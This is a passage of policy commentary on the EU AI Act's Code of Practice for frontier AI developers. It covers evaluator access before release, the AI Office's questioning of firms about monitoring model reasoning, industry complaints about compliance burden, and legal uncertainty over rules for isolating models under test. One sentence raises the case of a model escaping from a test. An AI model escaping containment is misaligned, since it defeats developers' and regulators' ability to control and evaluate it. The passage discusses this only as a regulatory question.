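She also points to Anthropic, which did not give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release. Days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. Either decision may have been reasonable, and the Code does not entitle any particular institute to test a model. But the public's protection changed twice within days because one company changed its mind, and a regulator should not have to depend on a company's changing decisions.

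The public list of such judgements that Martino Lena proposes would be most useful if the AI Office also said which answers it finds unconvincing. The monitoring of reasoning is an obvious topic to include, since the Commission questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic about it in November.

Industry has complained about burden and uncertainty. When the Code came out, CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Google and Meta, called it a disproportionate burden and warned that signatories would be worse off than companies that refused to sign. A few days earlier, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. Mistral later signed the Code.

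The warning about signatories should be taken seriously because outside evaluation requires time and money that a competitor that has not signed the Code may save. The AI Office could remove that advantage by demanding evidence of similar quality from signatories and non-signatories. But it does not disclose which companies it has questioned, so a signatory cannot know whether its rivals face the same burden.

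The burden is hard to call excessive for the largest developers, because a few dozen additional staff would cost little compared with training a frontier model. Mistral and other smaller developers have a stronger case that the burden is excessive, and the Code's relief for smaller companies only partly addresses that complaint.

Meta's complaint about uncertainty was better founded, but refusing to sign did not reduce that uncertainty, because Meta now has to persuade the AI Office that it complies without an agreed method for showing it. More than a year later, lawyers still disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. If it does not, the Code's rules on isolating unreleased models go further than the law, much as Meta said of the Code as a whole. The Commission would have to defend any fine before the EU's courts, which usually take years, but developers have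 to decide now how to isolate the models they are testing.
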